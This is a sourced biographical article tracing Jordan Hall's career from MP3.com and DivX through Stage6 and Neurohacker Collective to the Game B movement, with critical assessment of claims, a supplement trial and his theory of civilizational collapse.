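# Jordan Hall (formerly Jordan Greenhall): his career from MP3.com and DivX to Game B

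## Who is Jordan Hall, and which companies did he found?

Jordan Hall, who went by Jordan Greenhall until the late 2010s, is an American technology entrepreneur who now writes and speaks about society, religion and AI. He trained as a lawyer, worked for a few months at the online music service MP3.com, and in 2000 co-founded DivX, a San Diego company that made a popular codec (software that compresses and decompresses video or audio). Later he helped start Game B, a loose movement seeking a more cooperative civilization to replace the present one, and co-founded Neurohacker Collective, which sells supplements meant to sharpen thinking.

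Hall co-founded DivX and Neurohacker. There is only thin evidence that he founded a third company, a product-sharing website called PlaySwell. He did not found MP3.com, and there is no good reason to think he founded Neurensic, a Chicago trading-surveillance firm that has become associated with him.

In the outline of Hall's career below, the dates up to 2000 come from DivX's *Form 10-K* (2007), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

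- January to June 1999: vice president at MP3.com.
- July 1999 to January 2000: strategic consultant to InterVU, a company that streamed video and audio over the web.
- August 2000: chief executive and chairman of DivX, which had incorporated that May.
- October 2007: Kevin Hell takes over as chief executive, as DivX (2007) announced. Hall resigns from the board in December, according to socalTECH's *DivX Loses Greenhall From Board* (2007).
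- 2012 to 2014: while on the board of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, he joins Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive, in the discussions that become Game B. These dates rest on America 2's *Part Six*, an article that draws on an interview with Rutt.
- 2014 or 2015: co-founds Neurohacker Collective.
- From about 2019: appears in public as Jordan Hall.

### Two names and one stock biography

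In the 2000s he went by Jordan Greenhall. DivX listed its chief executive as "R. Jordan Greenhall", and the journalist J.D. Lasica used the same surname when he interviewed him about the company (Lasica (2004), in *The Engadget Interview*). The new name appears in 2019, when The Jim Rutt Show titled an episode *EP8 Jordan “Greenhall” Hall and Game B*, with the old surname in quotation marks like a nickname. He was simply Jordan Hall by the time he and Rutt discussed COVID-19 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Extra*, and the Green Pill Podcast (2022) also introduced him that way. He appears never to have given a public reason for the change.

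His business record is mostly under the name Jordan Greenhall, and his essays and interviews are mostly under Jordan Hall, so a search for only one name misses much of his work. Some directories have kept the old name. Live Forever Club's *Jordan Greenhall*, a profile on a longevity website, still used it after an update in May 2020.

That profile also links to his page on Neurohacker's website, and its text matches The Org's *Jordan Greenhall* word for word. The Jim Rutt Show used a shortened version. Big Think's contributor page, *Jordan Greenhall*, has the same first line but differs after that. The line says he is "now in his 17th year of building disruptive technology companies". If he started in 1998, as the Live Forever Club text says, his seventeenth year was 2014, so the line was out of date when Rutt's podcast was still using it in 2019 and Live Forever Club in 2020.

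So when four or five profiles agree about Hall's early life, they probably all rely on one source, most likely Hall himself or one of his companies. The story may still be true, but their agreement adds almost no support for it. DivX's annual report also came from a company he ran, but executives sign such reports and answer to regulators for them. This one gives months where the profiles say only "starting in", so it is more trustworthy when their dates conflict.

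### Harvard and 93 days of law

According to DivX, Hall earned a B.A. from Texas A&M University, summa cum laude, and a law degree from Harvard, magna cum laude. Zonebourse's *R. Jordan Greenhall*, an entry in a French investor database, instead lists an undergraduate degree from Harvard in 1997. That looks like a mistaken record of the law degree, because DivX gave his age as 35 at the end of 2006, which would make him 25 or 26 in 1997, about the age when people finish law school.

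According to his stock biography, Hall took up the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Manuel DeLanda, along with artificial intelligence and complex systems, in college in the early 1990s. At Harvard, according to the same biography, he spent time with the internet-law scholars Larry Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain and the philosopher Cornel West, looking at how technology and civilization shape each other. That could be true even if none of the three taught him much, and there is no outside confirmation of it, but the interests fit his later career.

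According to P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall*, a wiki page that reproduces a biography from a 2013 panel discussion, Hall hardly used his law degree, "practicing for all of 93 days" before he left for the internet business. The number is suspiciously neat, and the biography doesn't name a law firm. Still, a very short spell in practice is easy to believe, since he was a vice president at a music start-up by January 1999.

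### MP3.com and InterVU

Michael Robertson and Greg Flores had launched MP3.com in December 1997, after Flores noticed how many people were searching for "mp3" on a file-search site the two ran. The service gave musicians without a record label their own page, where anyone could legally play or download their songs for free. The company made money from advertising, and from the end of 1999 it shared some of its income with the artists, based on how often people streamed or downloaded their songs.

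The descriptions of Hall's job there differ mainly in how flattering they are. DivX called him a vice president, "responsible for developing and implementing the company's business and content development model". The 2013 biography on the P2P Foundation's wiki has a slightly garbled version of the same phrase, which suggests that somebody copied it from company material. The Live Forever Club text calls him "an early employee crafting strategy and product", and Green Pill calls him "one of the first employees". *The DivX Story*, from the business-news site Xconomy, calls him just an "executive".

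These accounts can all be true, since a young company can hire a vice president early, but they differ on when he joined. Live Forever Club starts his career in 1998 with MP3.com, while DivX's filing dates his arrival to January 1999. He may have joined in a smaller role in late 1998 and been promoted within weeks, or the biography may have rounded the date down. By the filing's dates, he joined about thirteen months after the launch and stayed for six months, which makes him an early employee but not a founder.

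Those dates also mean that Hall left MP3.com before the events that made it famous. The company went public on July 21, 1999, a month after he left, and raised more than $370 million. In January 2000, half a year after his departure, it opened My.MP3.com, which let people register CDs they owned and stream copies from the company's servers. The record industry sued, and a federal judge ruled that the copying infringed copyright. MP3.com paid $53.4 million to settle with Universal's record company, and Vivendi Universal bought the weakened business in 2001. There is therefore little reason to credit Hall with the share sale or blame him for My.MP3.com.

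Xconomy's account needs a small correction for the same reason. It describes Hall as an MP3.com executive when he used an early version of the DivX codec to download *The Matrix* and decided to track down the codec's maker. But that codec came out in late 1999, according to MIT Technology Review's *Digital Entertainment Post-Napster* (2002), and Hall had left MP3.com several months earlier. If the download happened, he was at InterVU at the time.

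Hall was a strategic consultant at InterVU, a provider of streaming-media services, from July 1999 to January 2000, according to DivX. His stock biography places him "at InterVU" without giving a title, and adds that the firm was later acquired by Akamai, a company that speeds up the delivery of web content. His jobs at MP3.com and InterVU both dealt with the commercial problem of getting large media files to ordinary people over the internet. DivX extended that work from songs to whole films.

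### Neurohacker Collective

After DivX, he worked as an angel investor and sat on the boards of research institutes. Zonebourse also names him as one of five founders of PlaySwell, a 2013 venture in Del Mar, California, whose website let users discover and share products such as books, clothes and gadgets. PlaySwell may well be one of his companies, but the database is not reliable enough to confirm it, since it lists the website under commercial printing and dates DivX to 1999, before that company was legally formed.

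Hall founded Neurohacker Collective with the philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger and others. Schmachtenberger later became one of his main partners in Game B as well. The company sells nootropics, which people take in the hope of thinking better, and its flagship product is a capsule called Qualia Mind. It has sold products under the Qualia name since 2016 and took that name for itself in September 2024. Its chief executive, James Schmachtenberger, said in a release from Qualia Life Sciences (2024) that the old name had become too narrow for a firm moving into longevity products.

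Hall's biography at Big Think gives a reason for his move from video to supplements. He had come to think that humanity was in a transition that would probably kill everyone but might end very well, and that getting through it would take an "upgrade of our individual and collective capacity for thought and action". A week on an early "stack" (a set of supplements taken together) persuaded him that such products could help.

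Qualia Life Sciences was founded in either 2014 or 2015. America 2 gives 2014, while Zonebourse and the company's own *Qualia Launches Improved Version Of Its Flagship Brain Health Formula Qualia Mind* give 2015. The safer choice is 2015 because it is the company's own date. The two dates may not conflict, since Hall's story about the early stack implies that someone was mixing formulas before he committed himself, and people date the start of a venture from different moments.

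His title also changed. Big Think lists him as co-founder and chief executive, Live Forever Club as chief strategist, and The Jim Rutt Show as executive chairman. The profiles don't date these posts, so their order is unclear. Zonebourse still lists him as executive chairman, but under the company's former name, so the entry is a poor guide to his current role, if he has one.

ConsumerLab, a supplement-testing service, put the price of Qualia Mind at $139 for a 22-day supply. Neurohacker Collective first tested the product in an open-label study, in which everyone knew what they were taking. After five days, participants had improved on tests of memory, concentration, reasoning and planning. This is weak evidence that the product works, because people get better at such tests by repeating them, and people who know they have taken a brain supplement expect to feel sharper. When the company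 registered a proper trial, *Safety and Efficacy Study of Qualia Mind on Cognition in a Healthy Population*, it acknowledged that placebo-controlled studies were needed to interpret the earlier results.

Neurohacker Collective sponsored that trial and ran it with the research firm KGK Science. Sixty healthy adults aged 18 to 75 took Qualia Mind and a placebo in turn, half of them starting with the placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. This design compares each person's results on the supplement with their own results on the placebo, so it can detect smaller effects than a two-group trial of the same size.

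The supplement reviewer Marcus (2026) reports in *Neurohacker Collective Review 2026* that the results were disappointing, with four cognitive measures slightly better than on placebo but none of the differences statistically significant. He adds that each arm lasted only five days, too short for some of the herbal ingredients to show an effect. His site carries shopping links for rival products, so the trial report itself would be a better source. ConsumerLab found no published results more than a year after the study ended, but its undated page may be older than Marcus's review, since it describes a formula that still contained bacopa, a herb that Marcus says the company dropped in September 2024.

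The trial tested the earlier recipe, and Marcus counts 13 new ingredients in the capsules sold today. A null result in sixty people over a few days cannot prove that the old version did nothing, but no controlled trial has shown that either version beats a placebo.

### Neurensic

Neurensic sold software to catch "spoofing", in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them, to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. Two of the founders, Hausladen and Widerhorn (2015), explained in a trade-association article that a simple rule cannot catch spoofing, because it is defined by intent, and a spoof can involve five contracts or five thousand and last for milliseconds or hours. Their program learned from examples of the conduct that regulators look for, searched a client's trading data for similar clusters of orders, and gave each cluster a risk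 score between 200 and 800. A high score meant that the pattern was likely to attract a regulator's attention, but the founders said the software could not judge whether the trader was guilty. Neurensic (2016) released the commercial version, SCORE, in October 2016, after a trial run with regulators and trading firms.

Every account of Neurensic's origin names David Widerhorn as a founder, but they disagree about the others. Trading Technologies (2017), a maker of professional trading software, announced on October 10, 2017 that it had bought the firm. It called Widerhorn founder and chief executive and Paul Giedraitis co-founder, and dated the founding to 2015. Voyles (2017), reporting on the sale for the futures industry's trade association, named Widerhorn and Blake Hausladen. Seedtable's *Neurensic*, from a start-up database and the weakest of the three sources, lists Widerhorn, Giedraitis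 and Sanjay Vohra. Such disagreement is common with start-ups, where "co-founder" can be a courtesy title. But none of these sources lists Hall, under either surname. He is also absent from Finance Magnates' *Neurensic Releases Cloud Based AI Surveillance Solution*, which credits the SCORE platform to Widerhorn and the chief technology officer, Cliff Click.

Web searches that pair "Hall" or "Greenhall" with "Neurensic" turn up no page that connects them. His own biographies, which readily mention his ventures, list MP3.com, InterVU, DivX and Neurohacker but not Neurensic. He could conceivably have held a small, unrecorded investment, but that would not make him a founder. The most likely explanation may be a mix-up with Neurohacker, which has a similar name and, by its own account, the same founding year, though this is only a guess.

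## What did he build at DivX, and why did he leave?

Jordan Greenhall, as Hall then called himself, built a company around the DivX video codec. Jérôme Rota, a French video technician, had released the first version in 1999. Greenhall found him, raised the money and ran the business for seven years, taking it from a hacker's free download to a Nasdaq listing. He gave up the chief executive's job in July 2007 to lead Stage6, DivX's video-sharing site, which was supposed to become a separate company but never did. He left the board that December, and DivX gave no reason.

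### Rota's codec

In 1999 Rota was 27, lived in Montpellier and went by the online name Gej. He had used Microsoft's video software to compress samples of his work so they would fit on a CD-ROM. That autumn Microsoft released a new version that wouldn't play them. He told Salon that he altered the software because he didn't want to compress everything again (*Escaping the Napster trap*, a two-part article on the company, 2001).

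Rota told Salon this work took about a week, while DivX puts it at a few hours in its own history of the codec. Microsoft had based its codec on MPEG-4, an industry standard for video compression. According to MIT Technology Review, Rota changed the installation instructions so that the old and new versions could work together, then combined the MPEG-4 video with MP3 sound. The result also worked with AVI, a common file format that Microsoft's new version had blocked. So Rota mostly removed restrictions from a good codec whose compression method other people had developed.

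He called it "DivX ;-)" to mock DIVX, a failed video-disc scheme from the retailer Circuit City that video enthusiasts hated for its copy restrictions. He gave it to friends, then shared it in chat rooms where about a hundred video experts gathered, and then put it on a website. People downloaded it 50,000 times in the first week.

It helped that DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, appeared at about the same time. People could copy a film off its disc with DeCSS, then use DivX to make the copy small enough to send. By March 2001 more than 12 million people had downloaded Rota's codec.

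### Finding Gej

Greenhall heard about the codec from friends at *2600*, a hacker magazine, and used it to download *The Matrix*. He told CNET in *DivX creator goes to Hollywood* (2002) that he then spent three months looking for its maker, and had to prove himself to a Dutch hacker group before it would put him in touch. "Nobody knew whether he was real," he said. Salon dates the first contact to February 2000, so the search would have begun around November 1999, soon after the codec came out. That timing fits his story, but the account is his own, and it suited a company that wanted to look daring.

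Greenhall, Rota and Joe Bezdek, an engineer who had been Greenhall's college roommate, incorporated as Project Mayo in March 2000, according to MIT Technology Review. DivX's annual report gives May as the company's incorporation date, so Project Mayo may have been an earlier entity or just an informal start. Rota explained the name by saying that mayonnaise, like video coding, looks easy but isn't. DivX counts five co-founders because Greenhall soon recruited others.

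The two Americans had never met Rota, and they planned to stay secret while they worked out how to make money. Then a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tracked Rota down, and in April the partners agreed to meet in San Diego and reveal the project. The article naming Rota came out on July 17. That same day, lawyers for the film studios showed a DivX copy of *The Matrix* at a trial over DeCSS. Investors began calling. By the end of the summer, Greenhall had raised $5.4 million for the new company, DivXNetworks, from backers including Zone Ventures and the Silicon Valley investor Tim Draper. A second round had brought the total close to $12 million by late 2002.

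Rota and the engineers the company hired developed the codec. They came from Italy, France, England and Russia, and at first they worked in a rented house near the beach. Greenhall handled strategy, money and management, and no account of DivX credits him with writing its software. Salon's reporter found him drawing the business plan on six-foot whiteboards and citing Gilles Deleuze, the philosopher he had read in college. He pictured an industry as a set of forces that a new technology such as DivX would disturb, and he thought the company had to work out the effects in advance. He said he used this way of thinking every day, but it is hard to tell how much it changed any decision, since most start-ups of the time also talked about disruption.

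### How a film fits on a CD

A film is a series of still pictures, usually 24 a second, and most of each picture repeats the one before it. DivX takes advantage of this, as other MPEG-4 codecs do. The encoder, the half of the codec that compresses, works roughly like this:

1. It stores a complete picture every so often.
2. It divides each of the pictures in between into small square blocks and looks for a close match to each block in a neighbouring picture. If a car has moved five pixels to the left, it stores the shift and any small difference that remains.
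3. It describes the remaining detail as a mixture of patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, and rounds off the amounts. It can round fine texture most heavily because the eye is least likely to miss it.
4. It packs the resulting numbers, using the shortest codes for the commonest values.

The player reverses these steps, but it cannot recover what the encoder rounded away.

A 650-megabyte CD holds 5.2 billion bits, so a two-hour film stored on one has about 720 kilobits a second for picture and sound. A 4.7-gigabyte DVD allows about 5,200, roughly seven times as much. If the CD version's sound takes 128 kilobits a second, a common MP3 setting, about 590 are left for the picture. At 24 frames a second, that is about 25,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, per frame.

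An uncompressed picture 640 pixels wide and 360 high, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes about 5.5 million bits, so the encoder has to shrink it more than 200-fold. Separate stills compressed that much would look terrible. But if the encoder uses 30 kilobytes for one complete picture every ten seconds, the other 239 pictures still get almost 3 kilobytes each, which can be enough if they store only changes.

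The encoder often has too few bits for a chase or a fight, where nearly everything changes at once, so it rounds so heavily that the blocks become visible. The second part of Salon's *Escaping the Napster trap* described fast scenes breaking up into small squares. The company's next codec detected such scenes and adjusted the number of bits it gave them.

Rota also studied research on human vision to decide which details to sacrifice. He told MIT Technology Review that he might reduce fifty shades of black in a background to one and use the saved data for people's faces. He said a DivX film was a tenth the size of the DVD. By the arithmetic above, a full DVD only needs to shrink to about a seventh of its size to fit on a CD, so he either slightly overstated the compression or was describing a smaller file.

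### Opening the code and closing it again

DivXNetworks could not safely build a business on Microsoft's code, so its engineers wrote a new codec. They released it in January 2001 as OpenDivX, also called "DivX ;-) Deux", and published the source code for anyone to study and change. More than a thousand people wrote in during the first week. Darrius Thompson, who led the free-software work, was soon organising over a hundred volunteers.

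Ordinary users were less keen. By March only 500,000 people had downloaded the new version, and most films online still used Rota's original. Veterans said the original looked better, though Salon's reporter compared the two and saw hardly any difference.

The code did not stay open for long. Later in 2001 the company briefly published an improved encoder, called encore2, then withdrew it and developed it into DivX 4.0, which came out in August. The company had a commercial reason to close the source, since it is hard to charge for a codec that anyone may copy and improve. Some of the outside volunteers who had contributed to the project used the encore2 code to start Xvid, a free rival whose name is DivX spelled backwards.

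The company then released DivX 5.0 in March 2002 with a party at a Los Angeles hotel, and users downloaded it more than a million times in two days. The basic version was free and a professional version cost $30. The company's deal with Gator, a distributor of pop-up advertising, had annoyed many early users. DivX joked about their anger in a poll on its home page, which included an answer calling the staff "corporate sellout bastards".

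### The piracy charge

By 2002 DivX was the usual format for bootleg films. A copy of *Spider-Man* was online the day before its premiere, and *Attack of the Clones* was online a week before its own. Greenhall acknowledged that pirates had driven the codec's popularity. Shahi Ghanem, the company's president, told Lasica in 2004 that pirates used DivX because it gave the best quality, and that they could do the same with any other video format.

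The founders replied that they wanted a legal market between the studios' terms and a free-for-all. Rota called this "a third way" and dismissed the pirates' talk of free speech as an excuse for stealing. Greenhall thought that people would have flocked to a paid service with every song on it, and that the record companies had lost out to Napster, the music-sharing service, because they waited too long to offer one. Thompson guessed that about a fifth of people would always get around copy protection, and that the rest would pay for something easy and affordable.

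Hollywood was surprisingly friendly to DivX. Jack Valenti, head of the studios' trade association, told Salon that DivX would be "a wonderful ally" once the films were encrypted. Encryption was a major condition for the association, which sent internet providers 54,000 letters about pirated films that same year. DivX added copy protection, and Greenhall said the studios would decide how it worked.

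The middle way existed, but it earned very little. Ghanem said in 2004 that DivX's video-on-demand system had handled more than 10 million secure transactions and that 75 content providers used it. Yet DivX (2007) reported to regulators that digital distribution and related services brought in only $435,000 of its $60.4 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2007. About 70 percent of revenue came from makers of DVD players and other devices, who paid a royalty on each device regardless of what its owner watched. The founders may have wanted a legal market, but their income didn't depend on it. Piracy probably helped them, since people with downloaded films had a reason to buy a player that could show those films.

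### DVD players and the stock market

Greenhall told Lasica that he saw the importance of consumer electronics about a year and a half after the company started. Few people wanted to watch films at a desk. To get DivX into living rooms, the company had to persuade chipmakers to build it into their chips, which had to work from the start because they were hard to upgrade later. Greenhall said this required a completely different culture from a software company's.

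He had also become less optimistic about the studios. In 2001 he thought they had learned from Napster, but by 2004 he was saying that big media companies cared about market power and waited for others to prove that a new market worked.

Device makers that met DivX's standards could put its logo on their products. About 3 million devices with DivX built in came out in 2003, and Ghanem expected 20 million in 2004. By mid-2007 the total had passed 100 million, according to DivX's *Form 10-Q* (2007), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The device business was much bigger than selling $30 software. Google also paid DivX to offer Google programs alongside its downloads.

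The company, by then called DivX, Inc., made a profit of $2.2 million on revenue of $33.0 million in 2005, according to socalTECH's *DivX Files For IPO* (2006). It went public in September 2006 at $16 a share. DivX sold 7,461,538 shares, and existing holders sold another 1,638,462. The shares DivX sold were worth about $119 million at that price, but it reported receiving about $111 million before expenses. The underwriters probably kept the difference, about 7 percent.

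According to DivX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2006), a group of early investors had paid $2.92 a share in October 2005 for preferred stock that would convert one for one into ordinary shares. At that conversion rate, their investment had grown more than fivefold in eleven months.

### Stage6

Stage6 let anyone upload videos and watch other people's for free, as on YouTube but in high definition. The journalist Mathew Ingram described it as a showcase for DivX's compression that wasn't designed to make money. Its popularity made it expensive, because DivX paid for the bandwidth whenever somebody watched a video.

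DivX's quarterly reports imply that Stage6 cost about $1.0 million in the first quarter of 2007. It cost $2.4 million in the second and $4.0 million in the third, and the company expected it to cost $6.0 million in the fourth. Revenue from the site was insignificant. In July, DivX also paid $2.0 million up front for video-search technology meant largely for Stage6, then wrote off nearly all of its value after the board decided to part with the site. The company made an operating loss of about $0.8 million in the third quarter, but would have made a profit of more than $5 million without the cost of Stage6 and the write-off.

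On July 24, 2007, DivX announced that it would spin off Stage6 as a private company under Greenhall (socalTECH, *DivX Spins Out Digital Media Firm*, 2007). In theory, the plan suited both companies, since DivX would shed a growing expense and Stage6 could seek investors to fund its growth.

Meanwhile, Universal Music had accused Stage6 of infringing its copyrights. On September 6, DivX asked a federal court in southern California to declare that it was not liable, or that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected it. That law shields websites from damages over their users' uploads if the sites meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material when the copyright owner complains. Universal sued for damages in another California district on October 22. The first court dismissed DivX's case in February 2008, but Universal's suit was still open when DivX described both cases in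 its *Form 10-Q* (2008).

The spin-off had collapsed by then. According to Neowin's *Stupidity, behind Stage6 shutdown*, which drew on a report by the technology site TechCrunch, the board met in late November to approve the separation and a deal with outside investors, but cancelled the plan at the last minute. Unnamed sources blamed a "battle of egos" among the directors and said that most of the Stage6 team quit. They may have been right, but people who have just lost a project are not neutral, and Ingram criticised DivX only on the condition that the story was true.

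DivX closed Stage6 on February 28, 2008, when the site had some 17 million visitors a month, saying it wanted to concentrate on licensing. A DivX employee told users that the site had always been an experiment that might fail, according to The Next Web's *High-quality video service Stage6 soon to be history* (2008). Given the figures above, cost alone could explain the closure, but not why the board would turn down a deal that promised to relieve DivX of that cost, if that is what happened.

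### His departure

Greenhall left DivX in stages. In July 2007 he stepped down as chief executive to lead Stage6, and Kevin Hell, the company's president, replaced him, initially as acting chief executive. In October Greenhall resigned as an employee but stayed on as chairman. He also agreed to cancel options on 495,000 shares that could have continued to vest while he was a director. Both October steps are consistent with him preparing to run a separate company.

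He resigned from the board on December 20, effective immediately. In the announcement, DivX's *Company Updates Stage6 Process* (2007), Hell thanked him for building "a strong company". The announcement also postponed the decision about the site. socalTECH wrongly reported the next day that DivX had already spun Stage6 out, which makes Greenhall look like the head of an independent business when he had neither the site nor his old job.

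The timing suggests that Greenhall left over Stage6. He had given up the top job to run it, and he was gone within weeks of the reported vote against the spin-off. The unnamed sources also suggest this, but nobody appears to have confirmed it on the record. Greenhall seems to have said little in public about his departure. His Big Think biography gives no reason for it, though it does give his reasons for taking up brain supplements.

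## How did Game B begin, and what was his part in it?

Game B grew out of conversations between Hall and Jim Rutt, who met through the Santa Fe Institute. Rutt wrote the paper that started the project, organised its meetings in Staunton, Virginia, and decided when to stop. Hall brought in an early member, coined the terms "Game A" and "Game B", and worked out much of the theory. The first group founded a political party, quarrelled and broke up by early 2014. The idea reached a new audience online from late 2017.

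### Rutt's paper

The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico researches complexity science, the study of how simple parts can interact to produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Rutt arrived as a researcher in 2002 and chaired the board from 2009 to 2012. Hall was a young trustee. In Denizen's podcast interview *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt recalled that they talked for three or four hours after a board meeting in about 2008 and found that they saw the world in much the same way.

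Rutt had believed since about 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a large publisher, that the economic system he worked in gave most people a poor life. He said complexity science mainly taught him how hard it is to predict what a society will do. This complicates any plan to redesign a civilization, and he later warned Game B's followers to be careful with the word "design".

In 2012 Rutt put his ideas into a paper. He described it to Denizen as a 64-page "brain dump", while America 2 describes a 65-page proposal for a new monetary system, so money was probably its main subject but not its only one. He sent it first to Hall, who suggested adding his friend Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist, to the discussion. Rutt called Weinstein "the third atom in the molecule". More people joined by email and in an online forum, and they decided to meet in person.

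### The Emancipation Party

Eight or nine people came to the first Staunton meeting. They decided to start a political party, although by Rutt's account they knew nothing about running one. The core group grew to 25 or 30, and members flew in every six weeks or so. Their Emancipation Party had about ten reforms, including:

- a "citizenship wage", essentially a universal basic income
- a new monetary system, to replace central banking and the practice of banks lending out most of what their customers deposit
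- a redesigned financial system
- radical transparency
- an end to the war on drugs.

Years later, Rutt still gave these ideas an A+ and thought they had been ahead of their time, though basic income had advocates long before 2012. The party did badly. Older people liked it, but younger people suspected it was a scam because it asked for dues. Rutt also admitted that its membership scheme was too complicated.

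Accounts differ on when this happened. Rutt told Denizen that the group first met in September 2012 and launched the party late that year. America 2, which also interviewed him, puts all five meetings, Staunton I to V, in 2013. Rebel Wisdom, which filmed interviews with the founders in 2019, gives 2013 as the starting year, as did Rutt in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Bonus*. These are all later recollections. Rutt told Denizen that the party's written reforms were still online, and dated copies could help date the launch. The writer Lydia Laurenson remembers meeting Rutt at a Game B dinner in 2013 (Laurenson (2026), in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*), which suggests that people were using the name by then but doesn't date the first meeting. Perhaps the party began in autumn 2012 and the wider project took over in 2013, and people who give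 the later year are dating Game B rather than the party.

Hall helped bring about that change. On a 24-foot whiteboard in the Staunton office, he drew the party with a ramp leading up to it. The ramp represented what became Game B, and over the following meetings most of the group decided that the ramp mattered more than the party. Rutt came to think that a few laws could not help a civilization whose institutions adapted far more slowly than its technology changed.

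Rutt credits Hall with coining "Game A" for the present order and "Game B" for its successor. Thor Muller, a technology entrepreneur, then suggested "Game B" as the name of the whole project. Both claims rest on Rutt's account alone, but he had no obvious reason to give others the credit.

Between the third and fifth meetings, Rutt also asked Hall to lead Deep Code, a research project on how Game A works and why it fails. Hall told Denizen that this work convinced him civilization was like a ship heading for an iceberg, unable to turn in time, so he began to think about lifeboats.

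### The split and spore mode

By then the online community had grown to perhaps a hundred people, and they disagreed about what to work on. Some wanted to design better institutions. Others thought that better institutions would need better people, and focused on practices such as meditation and therapy. Rutt leaned towards institutions.

Hall told Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, that he had come to Game B from the institutional side. She had assumed he belonged to the personal-growth camp, a natural assumption given that his next company was Neurohacker Collective. As a technology entrepreneur he was comfortable with institutions, while the thought of changing himself "felt really scary", but the personal-growth people interested him and he wanted to learn from them. He was frustrated when the two camps stopped cooperating.

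Rutt called off the sixth meeting in August 2013. In January 2014 the project went into what he called spore mode. The group would disband and its members would carry the ideas elsewhere, much as ferns and fungi spread spores that can lie in the ground for decades and sprout when conditions suit them. By 2019 Rutt and Hall agreed that the quarrel had rested on a false choice, because people build institutions and institutions such as schools shape people.

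### Hall's case against Game A

Hall explained his theory at length on Rutt's podcast in August 2019 (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*). He warned listeners that most of it was probably rough and that a good part might be wrong.

His story starts with bands of hunter-gatherers smaller than the Dunbar number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can keep about 150 stable relationships. Everyone in a band knew everyone else, so members could quickly spot and stop defection, the game theory term for enjoying the benefits of cooperation without doing one's share. Bands that worked together this well could invent the tools and customs for a new environment within a few generations, and people spread across the world. Eventually the good land filled up, so a band under pressure could no longer move on, and other people became a bigger threat than nature.

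Hall thinks Game A emerged in response, around the time that farming began. Its main invention was the formal role, such as king, priest or soldier, which lets strangers cooperate without knowing each other. With this and other tools, including writing and calendars, Game A societies solved three problems on a scale that no band could match:

1. They got enough from nature to feed large populations.
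2. They defeated or absorbed rival groups.
3. They contained defection among people who were strangers to each other.

He argues that all three solutions eventually stop working. To explain why the third does, he distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. An airliner is complicated, since engineers could in principle list every part and how they all fit together. A living bird or a group of people is complex, because it keeps changing in ways that nobody can list in advance. Laws are a complicated system applied to a complex one, so somebody always finds a gap in the rules. Officials add more rules, which also have gaps, and the families or factions that exploit those gaps prosper while everyone else is left worse off.

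For the first problem, Hall draws on Joseph Tainter's book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. People use up the easiest resources first, then need more and more equipment and specialists to get the same return. A shovel and a bucket may have been enough for Pennsylvania's first oil, while a modern offshore rig depends on a vast industry. Rivals copy a society's best technology, which is easier than inventing it, and may grow strong enough to overrun that society. Hall sees all three failures in the fall of the western Roman Empire.

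Earlier collapses were local. Other societies carried on, and much of what the fallen one had learned survived, so Game A kept advancing. Hall thinks this can't go on, because Game A now covers the whole planet, so nobody is left outside it to start again. Competition has also given it nuclear weapons and gene editing. In a second interview, dated November 18, 2019 in P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on the Emergence of the Game B of Universal Cooperation*, he described competitors who know a race is reckless but keep running because they expect the others to, and gave AI research as an example. He also estimated that a return to pre-industrial farming would feed only about one billion of the world's roughly eight billion people.

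Game B therefore has to preserve the trust found in a small band while including billions of people, without relying on formal roles and ranks. Hall said that he and Rutt had described the problem roughly this way by about 2013, and that it was still unsolved.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Hall told Denizen that people in a group of up to 150, the Dunbar number, are in effect always playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that in larger groups they drift towards defecting every time.

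In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always pays better. But suppose that after each round they play again with probability *p*, and that neither will ever again cooperate with someone who has defected. A player who always cooperates can then expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total, and one who always defects can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating therefore pays better whenever *p* is above one half.

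Hall is right that large groups lose a natural safeguard, because strangers in a city may never deal with each other again, whereas members of a band almost certainly will. But this calculation doesn't show that there is anything special about 150. Cooperation depends on whether cheats expect to suffer for cheating, and courts, credit records and customer reviews can make that likely even among millions of strangers. Hall would reply that such devices always decay eventually, but he can only show that from history, where his case is weaker.

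Much of his account of prehistory is guesswork. For example, he cites genetic evidence that about 90 percent of male lines died out around the time farming began, and suggests that the first Game A societies killed their neighbours' men and absorbed the women. The same pattern could appear without massacres if a few powerful men fathered most of the children for many generations.

Rutt also pointed out in the interview that bands raided each other, sometimes to extinction, and Hall broadly accepted his account. This is a serious problem for Game B. If bands fought each other, rivalry between groups is older than Game A, and the band is a model of cooperation only among its own members. Hall would have to extend the band's trust to billions of people and also end the conflict between groups, which bands never did.

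Hall's claim that every Game A society eventually collapses is hard to test, because any society still standing may just not have collapsed yet. The closest he came to proposing a test was a loose forecast about China. He saw its social credit system, a government scheme for scoring people's conduct, as an extreme attempt to manage complex people with complicated rules, and said that if his model was right, China would collapse within about seven years. That period ended in August 2026 with the Chinese state intact, though one bad forecast doesn't refute the whole theory.

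Rutt also asked whether faster technological progress might solve the crisis without a collapse. Hall agreed that people probably had the technical means to live sustainably, or soon would. But he thought they were losing the ability to agree on what was true, and that better tools alone would not restore it.

Rutt then asked how 150 hippies could take control of the energy that eight billion people use. Hall wanted between 1,500 and 3,000 capable people to build a complete small town, with its own schools, food and energy, and sell valuable products to the outside world. People would join because life there was better and more meaningful. Newcomers who had learned its ways would then found more towns, much as early Christianity spread. But to get from 2,500 people to eight billion, the population of such towns would have to double nearly 22 times. Even if it doubled every five years, that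 would take more than a century, and Hall believes there is far less time.

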